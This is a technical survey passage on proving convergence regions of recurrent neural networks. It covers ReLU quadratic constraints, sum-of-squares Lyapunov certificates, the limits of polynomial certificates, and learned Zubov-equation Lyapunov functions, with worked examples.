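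They tested the constraints on a two-state linear system with one ReLU in a feedback loop and searched for the largest loop gain at which they could prove convergence. With the ReLU replaced by a straight line of slope 1, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 1.087, so no certificate that covers all functions with slope between 0 and 1 can prove convergence beyond that gain. With the general constraints, they could prove convergence up to a gain of 0.89. The ReLU constraints raised this to 181.5 when the certificate considered twelve time steps together, but gave no improvement with one or two steps. In 20 simulations at a gain of 100, every trajectory converged.

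A year later, *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used constraints that link inputs and outputs at different times through a filter. With a horizon of four steps, the gain reached 221, compared with 0.91 for general functions.

These figures are for a single example and concern global stability. The networks in both papers have no bias, so doubling the state doubles the next state. If the origin of such a network attracts all states near it, it attracts every state, so there is no region to estimate. A ReLU network with several attractors needs biases, and then the constraints must apply to differences from the fixed point.

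In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) characterize every quadratic inequality that a layer of $n$ ReLUs satisfies. Their characterization has one condition for each on-off pattern of the neurons, $2^n$ in all, and $4^n$ for inequalities between differences. Only the ReLU layer and its mirror image, $-\phi(-v)$, satisfy all of these inequalities, and no quadratic constraint can describe the layer more tightly. With 50 neurons, $2^n$ is about $10^{15}$, so they solve a relaxed version instead.

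Their study also yielded a cheap new inequality. If the inputs of two neurons change by $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their outputs by $b_1$ and $b_2$, then

$$(a_1 - a_2)^2 + 2b_1 b_2 \ge 0.$$

It couples neurons in pairs and holds for differences from any fixed point. It has been used to bound how strongly a feedforward network amplifies changes in its input, but its effect on certified regions has not yet been measured.

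### Cycles

For a cycle of period $m$, the same methods apply to $f^m$, which applies the network $m$ times. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of $f^m$ at the first state is the product $J_m \cdots J_2 J_1$ of the Jacobians along the cycle. Its eigenvalues are the same whichever state comes first. If they all lie inside the unit circle, these methods give an ellipsoid whose states converge to the first cycle state under $f^m$. Since $f$ is continuous, the intermediate states converge to the other cycle states.

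The multi-step matrix inequality formulation of Vahedi Noori and colleagues applies directly to cycles. It keeps the state dimension unchanged and stacks the activations of all $m$ steps, each with its own sector around its operating point. A 50-neuron network with a cycle of period 10 gives a matrix with 550 rows, 50 for the state and 500 for the activations.

For cycles, the certified radius depends strongly on the box over which curvature is bounded, because applying the map repeatedly makes curvature bounds worse. The neuron $x^+ = \tanh(-2x)$ alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575. Applying it twice gives $\tanh(2\tanh(2x))$, whose slope at 0.9575 is 0.028 but whose second derivative reaches 13.3 near zero. Bounding the curvature over the whole line therefore certifies a radius of about 0.15. Bounding it only near the cycle state gives about 0.55, almost the value for the fixed point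 of $\tanh(2x)$.

A certificate for $f^m$ constrains the state only at every $m$-th step, and between those steps the trajectory may go far outside the ellipsoid. If this matters, one can place a separate ellipsoid with its own matrix $P_i$ around each cycle state and require that the network map each ellipsoid into the next, which keeps the trajectory in their union at every step. For the linearization, the requirement is $J_i^\top P_{i+1} J_i \prec P_i$ for every $i$, with $P_{m+1} = P_1$. Such matrices exist whenever the product of the Jacobians is Schur stable.

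## Polynomial certificates from sum-of-squares programming

An ellipsoid is symmetric about its center, so the nearest part of the basin's boundary also limits how far the certified region extends on the opposite side. For $x^+ = \tanh(2x)$, the basin of the fixed point $a \approx 0.9575$ is the half-line $x > 0$, but this symmetry limits the quadratic certificate to states below $2a \approx 1.915$.

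A polynomial of degree four does better. Let

$$V(x) = 27a^4 - x(4a - x)^3.$$

This function is zero at $a$ and its slope is $4(x-a)(4a-x)^2$, so it falls until $a$ and rises afterwards. Each step moves a positive state toward $a$ without passing it, so $V$ decreases at every positive state except $a$. The states with $V(x) < 27a^4$ are those between 0 and $4a \approx 3.83$, which doubles the length of the certified interval. The sixth-degree function of the same form, $5^5a^6 - x(6a-x)^5$, certifies the states between 0 and about 5.75. No polynomial certifies the whole half-line, because it would have to stay between 0 and a fixed level there, and only constant polynomials do.

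In several dimensions, the level sets of such polynomials can follow a curved boundary. Choosing the coefficients by hand is then impractical, so sum-of-squares (SOS) programming finds them by convex optimization.

### From squares to a semidefinite program

A Lyapunov function must satisfy two inequalities, each requiring that some polynomial is never negative. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) point out in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* that searching over all such polynomials is NP-hard. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming instead requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition but easier to check.

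Take $p(x,y) = x^4 - x^2y^2 + y^4$. List the monomials of half its degree, $m = (x^2, xy, y^2)$, and write $p = m^\top Q m$ with a symmetric matrix $Q$, called a Gram matrix. Matching coefficients fixes every entry of $Q$ except one:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\lambda \\ 0 & 2\lambda - 1 & 0 \\ -\lambda & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Q$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, it factors as $L^\top L$, so $p = \|Lm\|^2$ is a sum of squares. Any $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 makes $Q$ positive semidefinite, and $\lambda = 1$ gives $p = (x^2 - y^2)^2 + x^2y^2$. With $\lambda = 0$, $Q$ has $-1$ on its diagonal and is not positive semidefinite.

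Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, the same kind of convex problem as the matrix inequalities for ellipsoids. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, state the general theorem: a polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix. The coefficients of $V$ enter the equations linearly, so the solver can find $V$ and the Gram matrices together.

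Some polynomials, such as Motzkin's $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$, are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. A failed sum-of-squares search therefore doesn't show that no polynomial Lyapunov function exists.

### Restricting the inequality to a region

Decrease usually holds only on part of the state space. Suppose we want $p \ge 0$ wherever $g \ge 0$ and $h = 0$. It is enough to find an SOS polynomial $s$ and an arbitrary polynomial $t$ such that

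$$p - s\,g - t\,h \quad \text{is a sum of squares.}$$

Wherever $g \ge 0$ and $h = 0$, this gives $p \ge s\,g \ge 0$. The S-procedure uses the same argument with constant multipliers, whereas here $s$ and $t$ may depend on the state.

The map $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.5x^3$, whose basin is the interval from −1 to 1, shows why that matters. With $V = x^2$,

$$V(x) - V(x^+) = \tfrac14 x^2(3 + x^2)(1 - x^2).$$

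For the region $g = 1 - x^2 \ge 0$, the multiplier $s = \tfrac14 x^2(3+x^2)$ is a sum of squares and leaves zero remainder. Every sublevel set $V \le c$ with $c < 1$ is therefore a certified region, and together these sets cover the whole basin. A constant multiplier fails because the inequality at $x = 0$ forces it to be zero. Raising the degrees of the multipliers never weakens the test, but it requires more computation.

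### Writing a network as polynomial constraints

The three ReLU properties behind the tighter matrix inequalities are already polynomial constraints. For a neuron with input $v$ and output $u = \max(0, v)$, they give an exact description:

$$u \ge 0, \qquad u \ge v, \qquad u(u - v) = 0.$$

The constraints $u(u - v) = 0$, $u \ge 0$ and $u \ge v$ hold exactly when $u = \max(0, v)$, since the equation leaves only $u = 0$ or $u = v$ and the inequalities rule out the smaller. For a recurrent network $x^+ = \max(0, Wx + b)$, the outputs $u$ are the next state. The decrease condition then requires the polynomial $V(x) - V(u)$ to be a sum of squares in $x$ and $u$ after subtracting the multiplier terms for each neuron.

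The function $\tanh$ satisfies no polynomial equation, so a sum-of-squares program must either enclose it with polynomial inequalities or replace it. For $u = \tanh(v)$, the simplest enclosure is $-1 \le u \le 1$ with the sector condition $u(v - u) \ge 0$. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) tightens the sector by first bounding each neuron's input over the region of interest. It also constrains the slope of $\tanh$ between the inputs of pairs of neurons, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the network's size. With any of these enclosures, $V$ must decrease for every output the enclosure allows, including many that the network never produces.

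Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) replace $\tanh(v)$ with $u = 4v/(v^2+4)$, which the single equation $u(v^2 + 4) = 4v$ describes. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum whose controller has five layers of five neurons. With a fourth-degree $V$, the certified area rose from 0.94 to 58. The replacement gives the solver an exact description but also changes the controller, so the comparison mixes the two effects.

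The replacement can change the network substantially, because the new function peaks at $v = 2$ and then falls toward zero, while $\tanh$ stays near 1. In the one-neuron example, $\tanh(2x)$ becomes $2x/(1+x^2)$. The basins are still the two half-lines, but the positive fixed point moves from 0.9575 to 1 and the slope there drops from 0.166 to 0. A certificate for the new network does not apply to the old one, so it is better to make the replacement before training.

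Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose replacements that keep the original shape. For softplus, $\ln(1 + e^v)$, they use

$$u = \frac v2 + \sqrt{c + \frac{v^2}{4}}, \qquad \text{which satisfies } u(u - v) = c.$$

This is the ReLU description with a positive constant in place of zero. They approximate $\tanh$ by $u = cv/\sqrt{1 + c^2v^2}$ with $c = 1.171$, which increases steadily and levels off at ±1. This curve satisfies $u^2(1 + c^2v^2) = c^2v^2$, and the condition $uv \ge 0$ selects the correct sign of $u$. They also suggest enclosing the true $\tanh$ in a narrow band around the curve, which would help with existing networks, but leave the details to later work.

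### Networks with a hidden state

Detailleur and his co-authors also extend the method from feedforward networks to recurrent equilibrium networks. In this class, the next hidden state is a linear function of the present hidden state, the input and the neurons' outputs. The neurons' inputs have the form

$$v = C\xi + Du + b,$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden state, with any external input absorbed into $b$. The outputs $u$ appear on both sides, because $u$ is itself the activation of $v$. Running such a network can mean solving an equation at every step. A polynomial description doesn't have to solve anything, since it only lists the constraints that link each $u_i$ to its $v_i$.

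The equation must still have exactly one solution. This holds if every activation has slope between 0 and 1 and some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive diagonal entries makes $2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda$ positive definite. When the network controls a physical system, the analysis uses a state vector that combines the system's state with the network's hidden state. For a network running alone under constant input, the state vector is just the hidden state.

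The class contains ordinary recurrent networks with a single activation layer. Detailleur and his co-authors also list LSTM networks, whose gates multiply one signal by another. The linear form above has no such products, but they are polynomials, so one can add them directly to the constraints.

### Alternating between the function and its level

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) introduced sum-of-squares (SOS) estimates of the region of attraction for neural feedback loops, which are physical systems controlled by a neural network. Korda had earlier used polynomial constraints to prove global stability.

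1. Choose a region $D = \{d(x) \ge 0\}$, such as a box, and compute the range of every neuron over it.
2. Search for a polynomial $V$ that is positive away from the fixed point and decreases on $D$. If the solver finds none, shrink $D$ and try again.
3. Keep $V$ fixed and find the largest level $\gamma$ for which $\|x\|^{2k}(V(x) - \gamma) + p(x)d(x)$ is a sum of squares for some SOS polynomial $p$.
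4. Adjust $D$ and repeat.

Step 3 ensures that the sublevel set lies inside $D$, because the first term is negative at any nonzero state with $V(x) < \gamma$, so $d(x)$ must be positive there. The alternation is necessary because the full problem multiplies the unknown region by its unknown multiplier, which makes it nonconvex.

They tested it on three continuous-time systems. The first was the Duffing oscillator, a spring with an additional cubic force, with a controller of four ReLU neurons. A fourth-degree $V$ proved that every state converges, but when they replaced the cubic force with a sector condition, they could certify only a disc of radius 0.2. For a three-state system with 25 $\tanh$ neurons, a quadratic certificate gave a region close to the true basin, which they found by exhaustive search. For an inverted pendulum, also with 25 neurons, a fourth-degree $V$ gave a larger region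 than two earlier methods based on quadratic constraints, and two other methods found no certificate.

Sum-of-squares programming is harder to apply to recurrent networks because they update in discrete steps. For the Duffing oscillator, the discrete-time program was too large to prove global stability. In continuous time, a fourth-degree $V$ and a cubic system give a decrease condition of degree 6. In discrete time, substituting a cubic map into the same $V$ gives degree 12, and avoiding the substitution requires additional variables for the next state.

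### Optimizing the region itself

This procedure never asks for the $V$ with the largest sublevel set, and it leaves the choice of the next $D$ to guesswork. It also restricts $V$ to functions known to be positive away from the fixed point, because a more general search can go wrong. Detailleur and his co-authors show this with the unstable map $x^+ = 2x$ on the region $x^2 \le \tfrac14$. The function

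$$V(x) = \tfrac15(x-2)^2(x+2)^2$$

is a square and decreases at every nonzero state in the region, because $V(x) - V(2x) = 4.8x^2 - 3x^4$. But $V$ has a local maximum at the origin, so the decrease only records that states are leaving.

The error disappears if the region $Q$ is forward-invariant. Suppose $V$ is continuous and nonnegative, and decreases by at least $\|x\|^2$ in one step from every state $x$ in $Q$. Then $V(x) \ge \|x\|^2$ on $Q$, so $V(x) > V(0)$ whenever $\|x\|^2 > V(0)$. The remaining states form a closed, bounded set, on which $V$ has a minimum. If $V$ reached this minimum at a nonzero state, the next state would also lie in $Q$ and have a smaller value, a contradiction. The origin is therefore the unique minimizer of $V$ on $Q$, and $V(x) - V(0)$ is a Lyapunov function.

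This lets $V$ depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. For example, a term proportional to $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ is zero near the origin and contributes to $V$ only where that neuron is active. A low-degree polynomial in the state and the outputs is therefore a piecewise polynomial in the state, with bends in the same places as the network. In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) enlarge this family and allow products of constraints in the multipliers.

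Both papers make $Q$ itself an unknown, $Q = \{\sigma_q(x) \le \alpha\}$ with $\sigma_q$ an SOS polynomial, and require that every state in $Q$ maps into $Q$. The region therefore need not be a sublevel set of $V$. The algorithm starts from a small ellipsoid obtained from the linearization. It then alternates between raising $\alpha$ with the shape $\sigma_q$ fixed and changing the shape with some multipliers fixed. The second step requires the new region to contain the old one, so in exact arithmetic the region never shrinks.

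### The numerical results

The two papers report the same examples. One is a mass on a spring with a damper, simulated with an implicit update rule. Written as a recurrent equilibrium network, it has five neurons, two of which are linear. A fourth-degree $V$ proved that every state converges.

The other is an unstable two-state system with a bounded control input. No controller can stabilize it from every state, because once the second coordinate exceeds 2 in absolute value, it never returns to that range. Detailleur and his co-authors trained a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons on 62,500 samples from a predictive controller, and added two neurons to limit the output. The algorithm ran for seven rounds with sixth-degree polynomials and raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2.84. The final region is smaller than the set on which the original controller is defined, but it includes some states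 outside that set.

The solver worked to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and numerical errors are visible in the results. In the last round it reported that a problem had no solution, although the theory guarantees one. The published matrix for $\sigma_q$ is not positive semidefinite, because it has a zero on its diagonal and nonzero entries of up to about $10^{-5}$ in the same row. Setting those entries to zero is easy, but a strict proof would then have to recheck the inequalities in exact arithmetic, which neither paper reports doing.

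### Counting the cost

A polynomial in $n$ variables with half-degree $d$ needs a Gram matrix with $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows, one for each monomial of degree at most $d$. The solver must also match one linear equation per coefficient. For 25 variables the counts are:

| Half-degree | Rows of the Gram matrix | Distinct entries | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 351 | 351 |
| 2 | 351 | 61,776 | 23,751 |
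| 3 | 3,276 | 5,367,726 | 736,281 |

A ReLU network with 12 hidden units has 24 variables, 12 for its present state and 12 for its next state. At half-degree 3, a standard interior-point solver that stores a dense system with one row per equation would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory for this network, even if it stored only half of the symmetric matrix.

Detailleur and colleagues used only a sparse selection of monomials because the present and next values of two states and twelve neurons make 28 variables, and a full Gram matrix at half-degree 3 would have 4,495 rows. Detailleur and colleagues leave larger networks to future work, but they note that Korda's global analysis reached several hundred neurons, so the limit on network size depends heavily on the degree and on which monomials one keeps.

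### Stable systems with no polynomial certificate

Even unlimited computing power would not help if no polynomial Lyapunov function existed. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a simple system in continuous time for which that is the case:

$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

Every trajectory converges to the origin, because $V = \ln(1+x^2) + y^2$ decreases along it. The rate of change of $V$ is $-2(s - sy + y^2)$, where $s = x^2/(1+x^2)$, and this is negative everywhere except at the origin.

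Ahmadi and El Khadir prove briefly that no polynomial works as a Lyapunov function here. The trajectory that starts at $(k, \alpha k)$, with $\alpha$ and $k$ above 1, passes through $(e^{\alpha(k-1)}, \alpha)$ after time $\ln k$. A polynomial Lyapunov function would have to be smaller at the later point. But as $k$ grows, its value grows only polynomially at the starting point and exponentially at the later one. The same argument rules out ratios of polynomials.

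The difficulty arises far from the origin, where trajectories make huge excursions before they converge. On a bounded set, a polynomial can work. For any $c > 0$, the function $x^2 + cy^2$ decreases at every nonzero state with $|x| < 2\sqrt c$, which certifies the inside of an ellipse with half-widths $2\sqrt c$ in $x$ and 2 in $y$. *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (2007) proves the general result stated in its title. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) adds that, for polynomial systems, the Lyapunov function can be a sum of squares with a known bound on its degree.

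These theorems concern differential equations, but a similar argument covers a smooth recurrent network whose Jacobian at the fixed point $x^*$ is Schur stable. Let $W(x)$ be the sum of squared distances from $x^*$ along the trajectory that starts at $x$, so that $W$ decreases by $\|x - x^*\|^2$ at every step. On any closed, bounded, forward-invariant part of the basin, some polynomial approximates $W$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon\|x - x^*\|^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the error is too small to offset the decrease in $W$, so the polynomial is a Lyapunov function there.

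Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, the solver may not find one. The required degree may be too high to compute with, and the decrease inequality may hold without having an SOS proof. *Sum of squares certificates for stability of planar, homogeneous, and switched systems* (2018) notes that the converse theorems for bounded sets leave open whether such a proof exists.

The theorems also need exponential convergence. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a cubic system in two variables, with integer coefficients, that converges from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function even near the origin. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The system's linearization is zero, so trajectories approach the origin more slowly than any exponential. They also give a Lyapunov function that is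 a ratio of polynomials, which Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved must exist for every stable system whose terms all have the same degree. In a recurrent network, convergence is slower than exponential only when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian lies exactly on the unit circle, as in $x^+ = \tanh(x)$, where $x^2$ is still a Lyapunov function.

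## Learning a Lyapunov function that fills the basin

A polynomial of degree six in 25 variables has 736,281 coefficients. A neural network with 25 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons has 3,901 parameters. It doesn't require choosing monomials in advance, and its output can level off where a polynomial has to grow. However, fitting the parameters is no longer a convex problem, so training produces a candidate function without a proof.

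### Penalizing violations at sampled states

The simplest recipe draws states $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from a box and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max\!\big(0,\; V_\theta(f(x_i)) - V_\theta(x_i) + \varepsilon\|x_i - x^*\|^2\big).$$

Further penalties keep $V_\theta$ at zero on the attractor and positive elsewhere. A sampled state adds to the loss only if $V_\theta$ fails to decrease there by the required margin.

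This loss does not include the size of the certified region. Take the map $x^+ = 0.5x$ in the plane and the box $[-1,1]^2$. Both $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$ give zero loss for small $\varepsilon$. The largest sublevel set that fits in the box is a disc of area 3.14 for the first function and an ellipse of area 0.31 for the second. Training may produce either function. For this map, the separate containment test would still certify the whole box, but that test fails when trajectories leave the box before they converge.

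The box is a second problem, because someone has to choose it before knowing the basin. For $\tanh(2x)$ with the attractor at 0.9575, a box from −2 to 2 contains the other attractor, where no function can decrease, so the loss never reaches zero. A box from 0.5 to 1.5 avoids this but limits the region to that interval. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for samples. Samples from outside the region tend to make the sublevel set collapse toward the attractor, and samples from inside give no signal to enlarge it. Serry and colleagues (2025) judged that functions trained on Lyapunov conditions had not certified much more than fixed templates do.

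### Adding up distances along the trajectory

The remedy is to replace the inequality with an equation whose solution marks the basin exactly. Start with the sum of squared distances to the attractor along the trajectory,

$$W(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\|f^k(x) - x^*\|^2,$$

and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$V(x) = 1 - e^{-W(x)}, \qquad V(x) = 1 \text{ if the sum is infinite}.$$

If $W(x)$ is finite, the terms of its sum go to zero, so the trajectory converges to $x^*$. Conversely, if the trajectory converges to $x^*$ and the Jacobian there is Schur stable, the terms eventually shrink geometrically and $W(x)$ is finite. So $V$ is below 1 exactly on the basin. Many papers swap the letters $V$ and $W$.

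For $\tanh(2x)$, the trajectory from 0.1 passes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854. The squared distances to 0.9575 are 0.735, 0.578, 0.339, 0.104 and 0.011, and the rest are negligible, so $W \approx 1.77$ and $V \approx 0.83$.

| Starting state | $W$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | infinite | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.65 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.829 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.221 |
| 0.9575 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.663 |

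Near the unstable point at 0, each halving of the starting state adds about one step and about 0.9 to $W$, so $V$ approaches 1 there. $V$ also approaches 1 for large $x$, because the first distance is large. The states with $V \le 0.99$ run from about 0.01 to 3.10. Multiplying every squared distance by 0.1 before summing leaves the basin unchanged but moves the right end of this set to about 7.7. The scale matters in practice because a network cannot resolve values of $V$ that differ from 1 only in the eighth decimal place.

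Squared distances also fail when convergence is too slow. For $x^+ = \tanh(x)$, the squared state after $k$ steps is close to $3/(2k)$, so the sum of squares diverges even though every trajectory converges. The sum of fourth powers is finite. Serry and colleagues (2026) give the general condition that some power of the distance must have a finite sum near the attractor.

### An equation with one bounded solution

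Removing the first term of the sum gives $W(x) = \|x - x^*\|^2 + W(f(x))$. In terms of $V$, this becomes the discrete-time Zubov equation,

$$V(x) - V(f(x)) = \big(1 - e^{-\|x - x^*\|^2}\big)\big(1 - V(f(x))\big).$$

Inside the basin, the right side is positive everywhere except at $x^*$, so $V$ is a Lyapunov function there. Outside the basin, $V$ equals 1 and both sides are zero. The equation therefore holds on the whole state space, so the training box can extend beyond the basin.

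Serry and colleagues prove that this $V$ is the only bounded solution that is continuous at the attractor and zero there. A short argument shows why. Let $S_k(x)$ be the sum of the first $k$ squared distances. Applying the equation $k$ times gives

$$1 - V(f^k(x)) = e^{S_k(x)}\big(1 - V(x)\big).$$

If $x$ is in the basin, the left side tends to 1, so $1 - V(x) = e^{-W(x)}$. If $x$ is outside the basin, $S_k(x)$ grows without limit, so a bounded solution must have $V(x) = 1$.

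The condition $V(x^*) = 0$ is needed because the constant function $V = 1$ also satisfies the equation everywhere. They also prove that $V$ is continuous on the whole state space, including the basin boundary, which makes it a suitable target for a neural network.

### Continuous time and attracting sets

The equation is named after Vladimir Zubov, who worked with differential equations $\dot x = f(x)$. There the sum becomes an integral of the squared distance over time, which falls along a trajectory at the rate $\|x - x^*\|^2$. With $V = 1 - e^{-W}$, this gives

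$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) = -\|x - x^*\|^2\,\big(1 - V(x)\big).$$

Zubov's theorem allows other positive functions in place of the squared distance. In 1985 Vannelli and Vidyasagar studied the untransformed $W$, which is finite on the basin and tends to infinity at the boundary, and called it a maximal Lyapunov function. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, treat $W$ and its bounded transform as equivalent and prefer the bounded form for computation.

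In their example $\dot x = -x + x^3$, the origin's basin is the interval from −1 to 1, and $W = -\tfrac12\ln(1 - x^2)$. Doubling $W$ before the transformation gives $V = x^2$, which reaches 1 exactly at the two ends of the basin.

The construction extends to any closed, bounded attracting set $\mathcal A$ by replacing $\|x - x^*\|$ with the distance to the nearest point of $\mathcal A$. For example, the neuron $x^+ = \tanh(-2x)$ has a cycle that alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575, and $\mathcal A$ is this pair of states. Starting states 0.1 and −0.1 both have $W \approx 1.77$, and $V$ is below 1 everywhere except at 0. One function therefore covers the cycle's whole basin, whereas the ellipsoid method needed a separate center for each state in a cycle.

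### Turning the equation into a training loss

Training a network to satisfy an equation at sampled points is called physics-informed learning because most of its uses come from physics. Liu and colleagues combine three penalties.

1. The equation loss is the mean squared difference between the two sides of the Zubov equation over states drawn from a box.
2. The boundary loss pushes $V_\theta$ toward 1 at states known to lie outside the basin, and toward 0 at the attractor. Near the attractor, $V_\theta$ should also stay between two multiples of the squared distance.
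3. The data loss compares $V_\theta$ with values computed by simulation. The simulation stops when the trajectory comes close to the attractor or when the running integral passes a threshold.

The last two losses exclude the constant solution $V = 1$. The threshold is easy to reach when a network has several attractors. In the one-neuron example, a trajectory from −0.1 settles at the wrong attractor, and its sum passes 40 within 14 terms.

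They tested the method on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system whose basin is bounded by a closed curve. They trained small $\tanh$ networks on 90,000 states, then used the SMT solver dReal to find the largest sublevel set for which it could confirm the conditions. The table gives the fraction of the basin that this set covers.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Data loss only | Equation loss, no simulated data | Equation loss with 900 simulated values |
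|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 neurons | 151 | 84.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 2 of 30 neurons | 1,051 | 92.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| 3 of 10 neurons | 261 | 95.0% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Combining data with the equation gave the best result for every network and used one percent as many simulations as the data-only method. The gain over data alone is only one to three percentage points, however, and each entry reports a single network. In practice, the equation mainly reduces the amount of simulation needed. For a second system, whose basin is unbounded, the method could certify only states inside the training box.

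### Avoiding forbidden states

Recurrent networks update in steps, so they can use the discrete equation, whose loss needs only $V_\theta$ at $x$ and at $f(x)$, not its derivative with respect to the state. Serry and colleagues used this equation in 2025 to learn safe domains of attraction, where trajectories must also stay in an allowed set. They multiply each squared distance by a weight that is at least 1 on the allowed set and grows to infinity at its edge. If the allowed set is $\{g(x) < 1\}$, a suitable weight is $1 + 1/(1 - g(x))$. One forbidden state on the trajectory then makes the sum infinite and $V$ equal to 1. An earlier version of the equation handled constraints with a minimum, and they expected its kinks to hinder gradient-based training.

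In the one-neuron example, the forbidden band from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the target complicated. States between about 0.275 and 0.347 enter the band in one step, those between 0.141 and 0.181 in two, and those between 0.071 and 0.091 in three. $V$ equals 1 on each of these intervals and is smaller between them. The safe domain is an infinite collection of intervals that crowd together near 0, and no ellipsoid or polynomial of moderate degree can reproduce it.

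Their first two test systems were the discretized Van der Pol oscillator and the two-machine power system, with circular obstacles in the plane. For both, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons and compared it with the verified ellipses. Each ellipse ends where it first touches an obstacle, whereas the region certified by a learned function can bend around it. The learned function certified a larger region in both systems, though the paper shows these regions only as plots and gives no areas. They also certified a region for the four-dimensional power system, which had no obstacles, using two layers of 50 neurons trained on a box from −3.5 to 3.5 in each coordinate.

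These experiments are closer to recurrent networks than most work on learned Lyapunov functions, because the maps are discrete and the method does not depend on a polynomial or physical form of $f$. But the largest state has only four coordinates.

### Learning under disturbances

When an unknown disturbance $w$ enters the map, $x^+ = f(x, w)$, one starting state has many possible trajectories. A direct extension of the Zubov equation would take the worst disturbance at every step, so evaluating the function at one state would require solving an infinitely long optimization problem. Serry and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 paper by following all possible states together. Let $F(X)$ be the set of states that can follow a set $X$. Without state constraints and with squared distances, their function is

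$$V(X) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=0}^\infty \max_{y \in F^k(X)} \operatorname{dist}(y, \mathcal A)^2\Big).$$

$V$ satisfies the same equation as before, with sets in place of states. A set's value is never smaller than that of any of its subsets. Every possible next state belongs to $F(\{x\})$, so its value is at most $V(F(\{x\}))$, which is below $V(\{x\})$ everywhere in the basin outside the attractor. $V$ therefore decreases there whichever disturbance occurs.

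A neural network takes numbers as input, so the method must describe each set $F(\{x\})$ numerically, for instance as a box with a center and a vector of half-widths. Boxes suit recurrent networks well because, in $x^+ = \tanh(Ax + v)$, the possible next states form exactly a box if each neuron's input $v_i$ varies independently within its own interval. For $n$ neurons, $2n$ numbers describe this box. If the neurons share inputs, a larger box can enclose the set, but the estimate becomes more conservative.

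A varying input usually moves the fixed point too, so the attractor has to be a set rather than a single point. With $x^+ = \tanh(2x + v)$ and $v$ varying between −0.2 and 0.2, trajectories in the upper half settle into the interval from about 0.930 to 0.973. The theory covers this case, but in all four of the paper's numerical examples the attractor is a single point that no disturbance moves. The method also needs a small certified region to start from, and the paper describes finding one for general attracting sets as an open problem. For a cycle without disturbances, the linked ellipsoids around its states would serve as this starting region.

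Three of the examples have two state variables and one has three. The networks have two hidden layers, of 20 neurons for the smaller systems and 30 for the larger. On three of the systems, they compared their method with a network trained as if there were no disturbance:

| System | State dimension | Uncertain quantity | Trained without disturbance | Trained with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
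| Two-machine power system | 2 | Damping, 0.25 to 0.75 | No certificate | Certified |
| System with slow convergence | 2 | Strength of the damping term, 1 to 2 | Certified | Certified, larger region |
| Rigid rod under gravity | 3 | Pivot position, within 4% of the rod's length | No certificate | Certified |

The last two columns give results for certificates that cover the full disturbance. With certificates that left out the disturbance, the networks trained without it had the largest regions in all three systems. So a function that fits the undisturbed basin closely may have no margin for small changes to the map. Quadratic Lyapunov functions still certified an ellipsoid under the full disturbance in all three systems, but these ellipsoids were smaller than the new method's regions.

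The fourth example, a two-dimensional rational system, compares the method with an older technique whose Lyapunov function depends on the uncertain parameter. The learned region was larger, even though the new method allows the parameter to change at every step, while the older technique assumes it is constant.

Most of the extra computing time goes to the simulated values. In the power system, simulating them for 5,000 states took 1.9 seconds without disturbance and 278 seconds with 1,000 random disturbance sequences per state. Random sequences can miss the worst case, which makes the training values too low. This affects only the quality of the candidate, because the later proof covers the entire disturbance set.

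### Expanding the training region in stages

In high dimensions the basin may fill only a tiny part of any box that contains it. For a cart balancing a pole, the region that Li and colleagues found in 2025 occupied less than one percent of the final training box, so almost all random samples from the box fall outside it. They train in continuous time, and their network produces the controller as well as $V$.

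Their first stage uses the current $V_\theta$ to choose the samples. Since $V$ is below 1 on the basin and equal to 1 outside, gradient steps can move one batch of states to where $V_\theta$ is below a level near 1 and another to where it is as close to 1 as possible. The box starts small. At regular intervals, they simulate trajectories from the current region and enlarge the box to include the farthest states that convergent trajectories visit, plus a margin.

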